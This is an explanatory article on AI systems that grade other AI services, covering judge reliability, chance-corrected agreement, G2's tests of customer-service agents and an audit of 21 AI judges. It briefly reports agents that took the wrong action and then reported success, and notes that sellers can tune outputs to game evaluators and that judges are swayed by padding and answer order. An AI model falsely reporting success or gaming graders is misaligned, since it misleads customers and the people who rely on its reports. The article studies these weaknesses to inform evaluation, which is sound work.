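# AI evaluators that rate other AI services: reliability, gaming and use in consumer choice

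## What AI evaluators are and how their scores are checked

An AI evaluator is an AI system that tests or grades another AI system. Developers have used such evaluators for several years to compare language models, the programs that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Review sites, registries and marketplaces have since started using them to help people and companies choose among thousands of AI services. The rated service may be a model, a finished chatbot, a software tool or an agent (a system that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps).

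Buyers want ratings because they can't easily check quality themselves. Before paying, a customer sees the price, the speed and the look of the interface. Errors are harder to see, and some stay hidden after use. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of an answer with invented citations, a program that fails only in rare cases, and wrong medical advice that persuades a layperson. Economists call this kind of product a credence good, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* compares it to a taxi ride in an unknown city, where the passenger arrives but can't tell whether the driver took the right route.

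*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how hidden quality affects people's choices. Participants in a simulated market could delegate a decision, such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, to one of ten AI systems, or make it themselves. Some systems were "lemons", poor systems that looked like good ones. Without any information on quality, participants delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little over ten rounds of practice. Labels showing each system's accuracy helped them avoid lemons. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market.

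The experimenters supplied those labels. In a real market someone has to produce them, and sellers have a reason to publish their good results and withhold the rest, which creates demand for a third party.

Even an honest third-party rating may not help buyers choose unless they can understand it. Zhang and colleagues model two competing firms, one of which can offer an AI that is more reliable but slower and more expensive. If the extra reliability is worth v to a user, the slowness reduces that value by l, and only a share s of users can understand a quality certificate, then the average buyer perceives an advantage of s × v − l. If v is 10 and l is 3, the more reliable product looks better by 3 when 60% of users understand the certificate, but worse by 1 when only 20% do, before price is considered. The model is theoretical and has no market data behind it.

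### From an output to a score

The simplest evaluator is an AI judge, a language model that reads another system's output and returns a score or a preference. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, y = J(x, C), where x is the output, C is any accompanying material and y is the verdict. In practice, a program puts the task, the output and the marking instructions into one prompt, then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. This last step can fail. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists, and only 180 of its replies contained ten readable verdicts.

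The marking instructions usually include a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric more strictly, as a set of scoring levels developed with experts in the field, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote the document as guidance for outside evaluators.

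A judge can score one output at a time or compare two outputs and pick the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Single scores may miss small differences and tend to drift when the judge is replaced with another model. Pairwise comparison is less prone to both problems, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten services make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) adds checklist judging, which breaks one large judgment into many small ones.

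All of this assumes that the text contains the evidence the judge needs, but often it doesn't. An agent's report may look complete while the file it describes is missing, and whether a drug dosage is correct may depend on a guideline that the judge has never seen. An evaluator agent is an AI judge that gathers evidence before its verdict, for example by running code, opening files or using the service itself. A paper by You et al. describes a loop in which the evaluator picks a check, records the result and uses it to help choose the next check, until it decides to stop and give a verdict. Asking the same model five times and taking a vote doesn't make it an evaluator agent, since it gathers no new evidence. You et al. find that the gains over plain judges have been uneven so far.

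Some questions can be settled without a language model, by a deterministic check that tests an output against fixed rules, such as whether the database holds a record of a refund. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may tell the customer that it has booked the flight, but the test is whether a reservation exists. Such checks are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, but they are brittle. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's writers had foreseen.

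Most serious evaluations mix these methods. In Anthropic's example, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. An AI judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the refund policy it had looked up. Fixed rules check whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and closed the ticket within ten turns. The evaluator can then require the agent to pass every check or combine the results into a weighted score, and that choice alone can change which service scores highest.

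A service's behaviour also varies from one attempt to the next, so one good output is weak evidence of the service's quality. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). The 42% figure matters more to a buyer who needs consistency.

### The 2023 result

AI judging became common practice after Zheng and colleagues published their study. They wrote 80 two-part questions, known as MT-Bench, and collected answers from six language models. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters over 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the voters.

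Developers have long since replaced both GPT-4 and the chatbots it judged, and recent audits cover newer judges and harder tests. But people still cite the 80% figure, and two details behind it matter for anyone who reads a similar number today. First, agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so the judge was least reliable where a buyer would most want help. Second, the 85% figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

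### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgments of the same output agree. Validity is how well a score measures the quality people take it to measure, and a judge can have either one without the other.

An AI judge that always picks the first answer will return the same verdicts each time it compares the same pairs, so its reliability is perfect. But swapping the order of the answers reverses every verdict, so the verdicts measure nothing about quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) use this case in *Reliability without Validity* to explain why repeatability alone proves little, and their audit of 21 judges found two with a milder form of the same fault. This fault is called position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an output because of where it appears in the list. Zheng and colleagues addressed it by running each comparison in both orders and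 counting a win only when the same answer won twice.

Statistics can blur the distinction too. In Zhu's experiment, the judge got 4.7% of its checklist verdicts wrong. Yet KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that measures how consistently checklist items separate strong answers from weak ones, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the 180 answers differed from one another. In simulations with a fixed error rate, changing the set of answers could move it anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct labels was more informative. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they were missing and rejected only 0.1% of the points they contained, so it was lenient and would make services look better than they are. The study covers one judge and artificial answers, so these rates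 won't carry over to other judges, but the argument about the coefficient doesn't depend on them.

In its guidance, the international network asks evaluators to say in advance what they want to measure, and to compare the AI judge's scores with human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to favour qualities that a machine can score easily, which may not be the ones a buyer cares about.

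### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters who guess will agree some of the time. Kappa, a measure that the statistician Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes that share out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose an AI judge and a human expert each label outputs "pass" or "fail", and they agree on 85% of them. If each passes half of the outputs, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

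If each instead passes 90% of the outputs, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Kappa is low because the expert and the judge mostly fail different outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, each fails 100, but only 25 of these are the same. The judge therefore misses three quarters of the outputs the expert fails, and catching bad outputs is much of the reason for having a rating. A judge that passed everything would have higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of zero.

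Published results show the same effect. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, and explains that the gap can widen when one rating category dominates. The MT-Bench figures also fall when corrected for chance, using the agreement rate for random voters (50% without ties, 33% with them). GPT-4's agreement with people is then 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, compared with 0.62 and 0.45 for people with each other. GPT-4 agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, but that was a fairly loose standard.

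Kappa also doesn't determine whose judgment should be the standard. In another study the healthcare review cites, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If the human raters overrate polished prose, as the judge does, kappa will be high but the score will still be a poor guide to quality.

### Three meanings of "independent"

AI evaluators often call themselves independent, but the word has at least three meanings, and an evaluator can be independent in any one of these senses but not the others.

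Financial independence means that the rated service neither owns nor pays the evaluator. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) worry that leading AI companies end up "checking their own homework" in safety audits, a concern that also applies to ratings generally. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. *Article 31* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), which governs official assessors of high-risk systems, requires an assessor to be independent of the provider's competitors as well as the provider.

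A judge has independence of model when it runs on a different language model from the service it rates. A judge may show self-preference, rating its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, or family preference, favouring other models from the same maker. Zheng and colleagues found hints of self-preference in 2023. GPT-4 picked its own answers as winners about 10% more often than human judges did, and an early Claude model picked its own 25% more often, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference and there was too little data to settle the matter.

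Panels of judges are also less reliable when the judges share a model. If three judges each err 10% of the time, a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single judge, when they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as a part of reliability separate from accuracy.

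An AI judge is independent of the output it rates if only the output's quality affects the score. Other features of a text can sway human examiners too, but an AI judge receives the output through the same channel as its instructions. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded repetition that added no information. Two of their three AI judges each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and the third, GPT-4, did so in two. GPT-4 also accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, including some questions it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, though it sometimes copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given its own solution as a reference.

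### What a buyer needs to know

A buyer with an AI evaluator's rating in hand has three questions to ask about it.

An evaluator is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Checking this requires comparing its scores with correct labels or trustworthy human judgments.

A seller might game an AI evaluator by tuning outputs to what the evaluator rates highly, without improving the service. Where ratings come from many reviewers, a seller might also create Sybil reviewers, which are accounts controlled by one party that pose as independent reviewers.

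People and software can use ratings to rank every service on a single scale, or for matchmaking, which directs a particular user or task to the service that suits it. A router does this matching automatically, sending each request to one of several AI models according to predicted quality and cost. People can still use good information poorly. When Erlei and colleagues gave one group full details on every system in the pool, its members avoided the low-quality systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision.

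## A review site that tests customer-service agents: G2

G2 is a website where people review the business software they use at work. In August 2026 it published results from Agent Evaluations, a programme in which it tests AI agents itself instead of collecting customers' opinions. The results cover agents that answer customer-service requests.

G2 has a commercial interest in what it finds. Testing is free for vendors during the current trial period, but G2 plans to introduce paid evaluations. It reports that agents differ widely and that buyers want independent tests, and both claims support the case for its product.

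### From the test to the published score

For each category of agent, G2 builds a simulated company. The customer-service company has customers, account and order data, a written support policy and 38 working tools, which are functions the agent can call to do things such as look up an account or issue a refund. G2 connects the vendor's live product and configures it as a buyer would, so it tests the whole product, including settings and workflows, not just the language model.

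G2 gives every agent the same 50 tasks, drawn from research with buyers, partner companies and invented edge cases. An AI system plays the customer, and G2 keeps the full conversation and a log of the agent's actions. The vendor can then point out mistakes in the set-up. G2 corrects any it confirms and runs the test again, but vendors can't change a score. The result appears on the product's page, separate from customer reviews and the vendor's own claims.

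G2 shows three of the 50 tasks in full, and all three resemble the work of G2's own support desk. In one, a customer who signs in to G2 with a Google account can't get in and asks whether G2 can reset the Google password. The correct answer is that only Google can do that. According to G2's page on *Fin*, Intercom's agent, Fin asked for the customer's email address, looked up the account, saw that it was active and used Google sign-in, and sent the customer to Google's account recovery. Fin passed, with 5 out of 5 on every measure.

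G2's page on *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* includes the same task. HubSpot's agent gave the right advice in its first reply, without asking who the customer was. It also passed, but an AI judge gave it only 3 out of 5 for policy compliance because the company's policy requires an identity check first. The judge noted that the agent had exposed no account data, and many customers would have preferred the quicker answer. The policy score measures how well an agent follows its rules, including rules that don't help the customer in a particular case.

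### How the points add up

The headline score is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the value of task i, currently 5 points for every task, and sᵢ is the result, which is 0 for a failed or missing task. The maximum is 250 points. Fin passed 33.5 tasks on average, so it scored 167.5 points, or 67%.

AI judges rate accuracy (whether evidence supports the agent's claims), policy compliance and relevance. A deterministic check measures completeness, which is whether the required outcomes happened in the company's systems. The judges' ratings don't count toward the headline score.

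G2's *Agent Evaluations*, the programme's documentation page, lists all four measures and describes an "Overall Score" that sums the task results. It doesn't mention that this score leaves out the judges' ratings or that it averages over several runs. G2 explains both points on its methodology page, where it calls the number a "task success score". A development copy of that page gives the same formula under the name "Overall Score", which confirms that the two names refer to one measure. The formula allows partial credit, with task results between 0 and 1, but the totals for Fin and HubSpot are exactly five points per passed task, so neither seems to have received any.

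The HubSpot figures below come from a development copy of G2's site and may differ from the live ones.

| | Fin | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Google sign-in | Passed, policy 5/5 | Passed, policy 3/5 |
| Status of a category request | Passed, policy 3/5 | Passed, policy 5/5 |
| Disputing a rejected review | Passed, policy 4/5 | Failed, policy 3/5 |
| All 50 tasks | 67% passed (2 runs) | 37% passed (4 runs) |
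| Accuracy, all tasks | 93% | 83% |
| Policy compliance, all tasks | 70% | 69% |

The two agents score almost the same on policy compliance but differ by 30 points on completed tasks, so it matters a good deal which score a buyer looks at.

The disputed review shows the value of checking the company's records. HubSpot's agent explained the dispute, asked for confirmation and tried to open a case, but it sent an empty value in a gift-card field and the system returned an error. The grader marked all four published criteria as met, and the accuracy judge gave full marks because the agent had admitted that no case was open. The agent still failed, presumably because the records contained no case.

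Some of the other results don't fully fit the word "deterministic", though. In the sign-in task, the agent doesn't have to change anything in the database, so a pass depends largely on what it says. G2 lists three criteria for that task, including that the agent explained why G2 can't reset the password, and each has a written explanation from a grader. The note beside the completeness mark reads "Derived deterministically from env/nl assertion coverage". This appears to mean that a fixed formula counts checks on the environment along with natural-language criteria that a grader has marked as met. If the grader is a language model, as its explanations suggest, the headline score depends partly on an AI judge.

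The judges' written reasons vary in quality. In Fin's dispute task, the policy judge first wrote that Fin had opened the case without permission. After reviewing the conversation, it found that Fin did have permission, and it took off a point for something else. The final score may well be right, but a second attempt could plausibly come out a point higher or lower. G2's methodology page doesn't give the name of the model behind the judges or how often they agree with people.

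### The open method behind the test

G2 based its test on τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench"), an open method that Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). Most of them worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and appears in G2's listings. An AI system plays the customer, who could only talk in the earlier τ-bench but can also act in τ²-bench. For example, when a phone has no data connection, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through it.

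Barres and colleagues built their phone-support tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it (switch airplane mode on), an action that repairs it (switch it off) and an assertion that tests the result (the phone is connected). A program combined these faults into 2,285 tasks. It checked that the listed repairs solve each task, and that the task stays unsolved until the agent or customer has made all of them. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks. The assertions are deterministic, so scoring doesn't require an AI judge.

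They also measured how much harder the work becomes with a customer involved. The success rate of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell by 18 points when it had to guide a customer instead of controlling every tool itself. The rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, fell by 25 points. Newer models have replaced both, but the result is a good reason to test an agent in conversation.

Each task ran four times. G2 publishes only the average, while Barres and colleagues also reported pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k attempts.

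### What ten agents scored

In G2's *We put 10 AI support agents to work at the same company* (2026), overall scores ranged from 34% to 97%. That is about 17 completed tasks for the weakest agent and 48 or 49 for the strongest. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 97%, relevance from 66% to 99% and policy compliance from 60% to 95%.

Some agents answered before checking the customer's record, and some handed off requests they could have resolved. Others took the wrong action and reported success. This last failure is the worst for a buyer, because the customer leaves satisfied even though the problem hasn't been solved.

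Frankie Li, G2's vice president of data science, attributes the gap to the software around the model. Products that let the agent work directly from the policy and tools scored at least 20% higher than products that sent every request through the vendor's own workflow builder. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of ten products that differ in many other ways can't establish it. G2's set-up may also have contributed, since a vendor's engineers might build better workflows than an outside tester.

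G2 planned to refresh the results in November 2026 and every quarter after that. In early December its site still listed the November round as upcoming, and no new scores had appeared.

Old scores in this market deserve some suspicion. Earlier in 2026, G2 displayed results from a predecessor programme, G2's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which a company called Swept AI ran and G2 described as experimental. In March, G2 showed an overall score of 48 for the agent of Tidio, a maker of customer-support software. By June, the score in G2's *Tidio AI Agent Performance* was 74. The agent may have improved or the test may have changed, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which. The average conversation in the predecessor programme took 1.0 turns to resolve, so it can't have tested much of the back-and-forth that the new tasks involve.

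### How far 50 tasks can separate two agents

Suppose an agent would succeed at 80% of all the requests that the 50 tasks are meant to represent. Its score on one run will vary with the luck of the draw, and the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

The 95% range is about 11 points either way, so an agent whose true rate is 80% could easily score 70% or 90%. The standard error of the difference between two such agents is about 8 points if their errors are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of roughly 16 points or more.

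Giving both agents the same tasks helps somewhat, because a hard task tends to lower both scores, but a small gap can still easily arise by chance. Suppose one agent passes 40 tasks and another passes 37, with six tasks that only the first passes and three that only the second passes. Nine tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The 30-point gap between Fin and HubSpot is well outside the range that chance would easily produce, and so is the gap between 34% and 97%. This evidence isn't enough to rank agents that are a few points apart.

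Running the test several times would reduce the error, but G2's statements about repeats don't quite agree. Its methodology page describes repeated task runs as "planned", yet its product pages list two runs for Fin and four for HubSpot. G2 also reports 2,150 assigned conversations for ten agents, which at 50 tasks per run is equivalent to 43 complete runs, or an average of 4.3 per agent. "Planned" may refer to a fixed number of repeats for every agent, or to a measure of consistency such as pass^k. G2 gives no margin of error for the scores.

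Repeating the same tasks also helps less than one might expect from the number of runs. If an agent always passes the same 40 tasks and always fails the other ten, a hundred runs will give the same 80%, and the uncertainty about how it would do on other requests stays at 5.7 points. If instead each attempt at any task independently has an 80% chance of success, four runs cut the uncertainty to 2.8 points. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. More tasks would reduce the uncertainty in either case.

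The vendor's review before publication could also bias the scores. Vendors have reason to look for set-up mistakes only in the tasks their agents failed. Suppose an agent with a true pass rate of 80% fails ten tasks by bad luck and gets a second attempt at three of them. It will pass 2.4 of those on average, which adds almost 5 points to its score. G2 limits this by accepting only valid complaints. It would help to know how many complaints each vendor made, and whether G2 then repeated the whole set or only the affected tasks.

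### The simulated customer as a source of error

G2's examples show how much the simulated customer can help an agent. In the task about a category request, a software vendor asks about the status of its request. Fin looked up the status, which was "pending". HubSpot's agent couldn't retrieve it and sent the customer to a web portal. The simulated customer opened the portal, found no status there, refreshed another page, and then told the agent that the request was pending. The agent repeated this and met the criterion for explaining the request's status. Both agents earned five points, although a real customer might have given up long before finding the answer.

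In the dispute task, the policy requires the agent to explain the proposed case and wait for separate confirmation before opening it. The simulated customer told both agents to do this, in identical words, so the conversations don't show whether either agent would have followed the rule unprompted. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of simulated customers, addresses this kind of problem. A simulated customer that leaks information, invents facts or stops early changes the agent's task, even when the scoring stays the same.

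Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations for such errors. The simulated customer made at least one mistake in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of phone-support ones. Most mistakes were harmless, but they made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of phone-support ones. The phone-support customers did better because their tools limited what they could do. G2 also gives its simulated customers tools, and its best agent's 97% implies that mistakes that made the task impossible were rare in that agent's runs. Milder mistakes, which make a task easier, wouldn't show up in that figure.

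The choice of model to play the customer also affects an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate moved from 67% to 76%, a shift larger than the standard error of a 50-task test.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 31% of Americans. Where it had succeeded in three of five attempts, it succeeded with only 39%. Some of the first difference is expected, since five failures in a row will include some bad luck, but luck is less likely to explain the second. The agent also completed 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American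 Vernacular English, a gap that remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a larger study with similar findings, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers volunteered more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave the agent higher ratings.

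If every agent faces the same simulated customer, some of these errors will cancel out when the agents are compared. Others won't, because a patient customer gives the biggest advantage to agents that leave work to the customer. A score of 80% does not mean that an agent will resolve 80% of a company's real requests.

### Private tasks, missing vendors and future fees

G2 keeps most of the tasks private so that vendors can't tune their products to the test. This also prevents outsiders from checking whether the 47 private tasks are realistic or correctly marked. Vendors can probably learn more about these tasks than the public can, because the tests run on their live products, which would normally log the simulated customers' messages.

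Some well-known vendors have no score. G2 reports that Decagon declined to take part and that Sierra is under evaluation, but G2's page on *Decagon* and the Sierra entry in G2's *Customer Experience AI Agent agents* are both labelled "Not evaluated". G2's page on *Zendesk* has the same label, although G2's *Zendesk for Customer Service AI Agent Performance* reports that Zendesk scored 96 in the predecessor programme. A buyer who looks only at these pages can't tell whether a vendor declined to take part or is under evaluation, but will still find Decagon's own claim that it resolves 70% of chats and calls.

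A vendor may refuse testing for reasons other than a poor product. According to G2, Decagon and Sierra both have engineers work with each client instead of selling a product that clients set up alone, and a standard test may not suit that model. But vendors can also request an evaluation, and those that expect to do well have more reason to ask. The ten tested agents may therefore be better than the market as a whole.

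Once G2 charges for evaluations, it will presumably take money from the companies it rates. It would then no longer be financially independent of them, even if no vendor could alter a score. The same arrangement distorted pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### From a shortlist to a purchase

G2 surveyed more than 1,000 buyers in August 2026. When asked which tests they trust most, 73% chose open research or independent test labs and 11% chose tests published by vendors. Only 15% counted evaluation sites among their key sources when researching a purchase, so many buyers who trust independent tests don't yet rely on them. It is also unclear whether buyers would regard a site that vendors pay as an independent lab. The head of customer experience at the gym chain PureGym told G2 that they would trust the numbers but still want to speak to one of the vendor's customers, "ideally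 without the vendor present".

G2 advises buyers to use independent evaluations to draw up a shortlist, then test the finalists on their own policies, systems and costs. One buyer ran two agents side by side on 1% of its traffic for three to six months before choosing. Such a trial involves real customers and can compare agents more precisely than G2's test. If a company handles 100,000 conversations a month and splits 1% of them between two agents, each will have handled about 1,500 after three months. At a success rate of around 80%, the standard error of the difference between them is then about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 8 for a single run of G2's test.

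A cautious buyer would shortlist every agent within about 15 points of the top-scoring one. A stricter cutoff would save some time in the pilot but could exclude the best product.

The test should also resemble the buyer's own business. G2's page on Gorgias, an agent for online shops, includes a separate test with simulated requests to shops that use Shopify. Gorgias passed 30 of 48 tasks, or 63%. G2 keeps this result off the main leaderboard because the tasks differ, but a shop owner may learn more from it than from the leaderboard. The page also gives an automation rate of 74% from the vendor's own evaluation, which G2 labels "Not Verified". This is the share of conversations that finished without a handover to a person or a redirection to email or phone. It isn't comparable with the 63% because a conversation can finish that way without solving the customer's problem.

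These scores leave out some of the factors that decide a purchase. One buyer rejected a vendor after being quoted $100,000 to connect the agent to existing software. Others weighed an agent that takes six months to set up and resolves 50% of requests against one that takes a month and resolves 30%. If requests arrive at a steady rate and neither agent resolves any during set-up, the slower one catches up in total requests resolved 13.5 months after set-up begins. The damage an error could do also matters. At a large Canadian financial company, the agent answers questions on its own, but a person must approve any transaction. Such a company might reasonably choose an agent with a lower headline score but better policy compliance, provided it has checked the policy marks against its own rules.

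## An audit of 21 AI judges

G2 doesn't publish how often its AI judges agree with people, so evidence of how far to trust such judges has to come from tests run elsewhere. In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published a test of 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, based on about 541,000 judgments.

Every judge was a general-purpose language model, such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, given the same instructions. Norman and colleagues ran them in March and April 2026 at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation from a model's replies. They also switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so the models might judge differently when they reason at length first.

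### Three benchmarks, three tests

MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons, each labelled with the answer people preferred or as a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page describes 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the judge must pick the correct answer in each pair rather than the preferred one. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Its standard loading software always puts the preferred answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order.

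The audit measured the judges' agreement with the labels on all three benchmarks. It also tested 17 of the judges for consistency by repeating each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times and by swapping the order of the answers. A bias test on MT-Bench measured whether each of the 21 judges favoured longer answers or answers in a particular position.

The table shows six of the judges. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

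| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Changed by order, MT-Bench | Changed by order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
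| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The judges' kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, but much more widely on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Their progress at recognising correct answers was therefore almost invisible on MT-Bench, which tests preferences.

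The rankings change accordingly, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from fifth place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench and MiniMax M2.7 rising from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is noise, since the standard error of a kappa on MT-Bench is at least 0.014 and only 0.03 separates fifth place from 15th. Llama's drop in score on JudgeBench is too large for noise to explain. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift in rank as 14 places, but its full table shows 15. Leaving out one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduces the ranks in the main text.

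### Ties account for about half of the gap

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explanation is incomplete because their raw figure excludes ties, while their kappa appears to include them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has 84.9% agreement with people but a published kappa of 0.51, a gap of 34 points. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.51 implies a raw agreement of about 67% with ties included. So roughly 17 of the 34 points come from counting ties and 16 from correcting for chance. The split depends on how often people and the judge declare ties. If people do so 20% of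 the time and the judge 4%, about 15 points come from counting ties and 19 from correcting for chance.

When both the judge and people pick a winner, they pick the same one 84.9% of the time. Counting ties also tests whether the judge declares a tie when people see no real difference, and judges are much worse at that. A rating site that never declares a tie will present many small differences to buyers as real ones.

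Counting ties can change which judge ranks higher. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa, presumably because it declared more ties. Raw agreement excludes ties, but every tie on JudgeBench is an error because one answer in each pair is correct.

### When people disagree with each other

A kappa of 0.51 is close to the level of agreement between people on MT-Bench. With ties counted, people's kappa with each other was only 0.45 on the first part of each question, and the votes that Zheng and colleagues collected on the second part give about 0.50. The best judges in the audit are therefore already at the human level on this benchmark, which leaves little room to detect a better one.

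An AI judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other without judging any better than they do. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a random person 80% of the time but be wrong for the 20% of customers who prefer B.

Some disagreements between people and AI judges are human mistakes. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. It is hard to know how often they had noticed an error and how often they were persuaded by a fluent argument.

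Clearer marking criteria reduce the problem. *BLUEX v2* (2026) had two reviewers mark answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-or-no criteria, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.82. An AI judge reached only 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, mostly because it passed answers that they failed. MT-Bench's noisier labels could have hidden such a gap.

A judge that reaches the human level on one task may also still fall short on another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of 54 judges matched or exceeded that level. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, was among the highest scorers at 0.813, but it came last on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' audit.

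### Order, repetition and length

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignores position would pick the first answer in half of its verdicts, so the bias is the distance between a judge's actual share of first-answer verdicts and one half. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. The bias was highest for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, whose verdicts split roughly 69 to 31 between the two positions.

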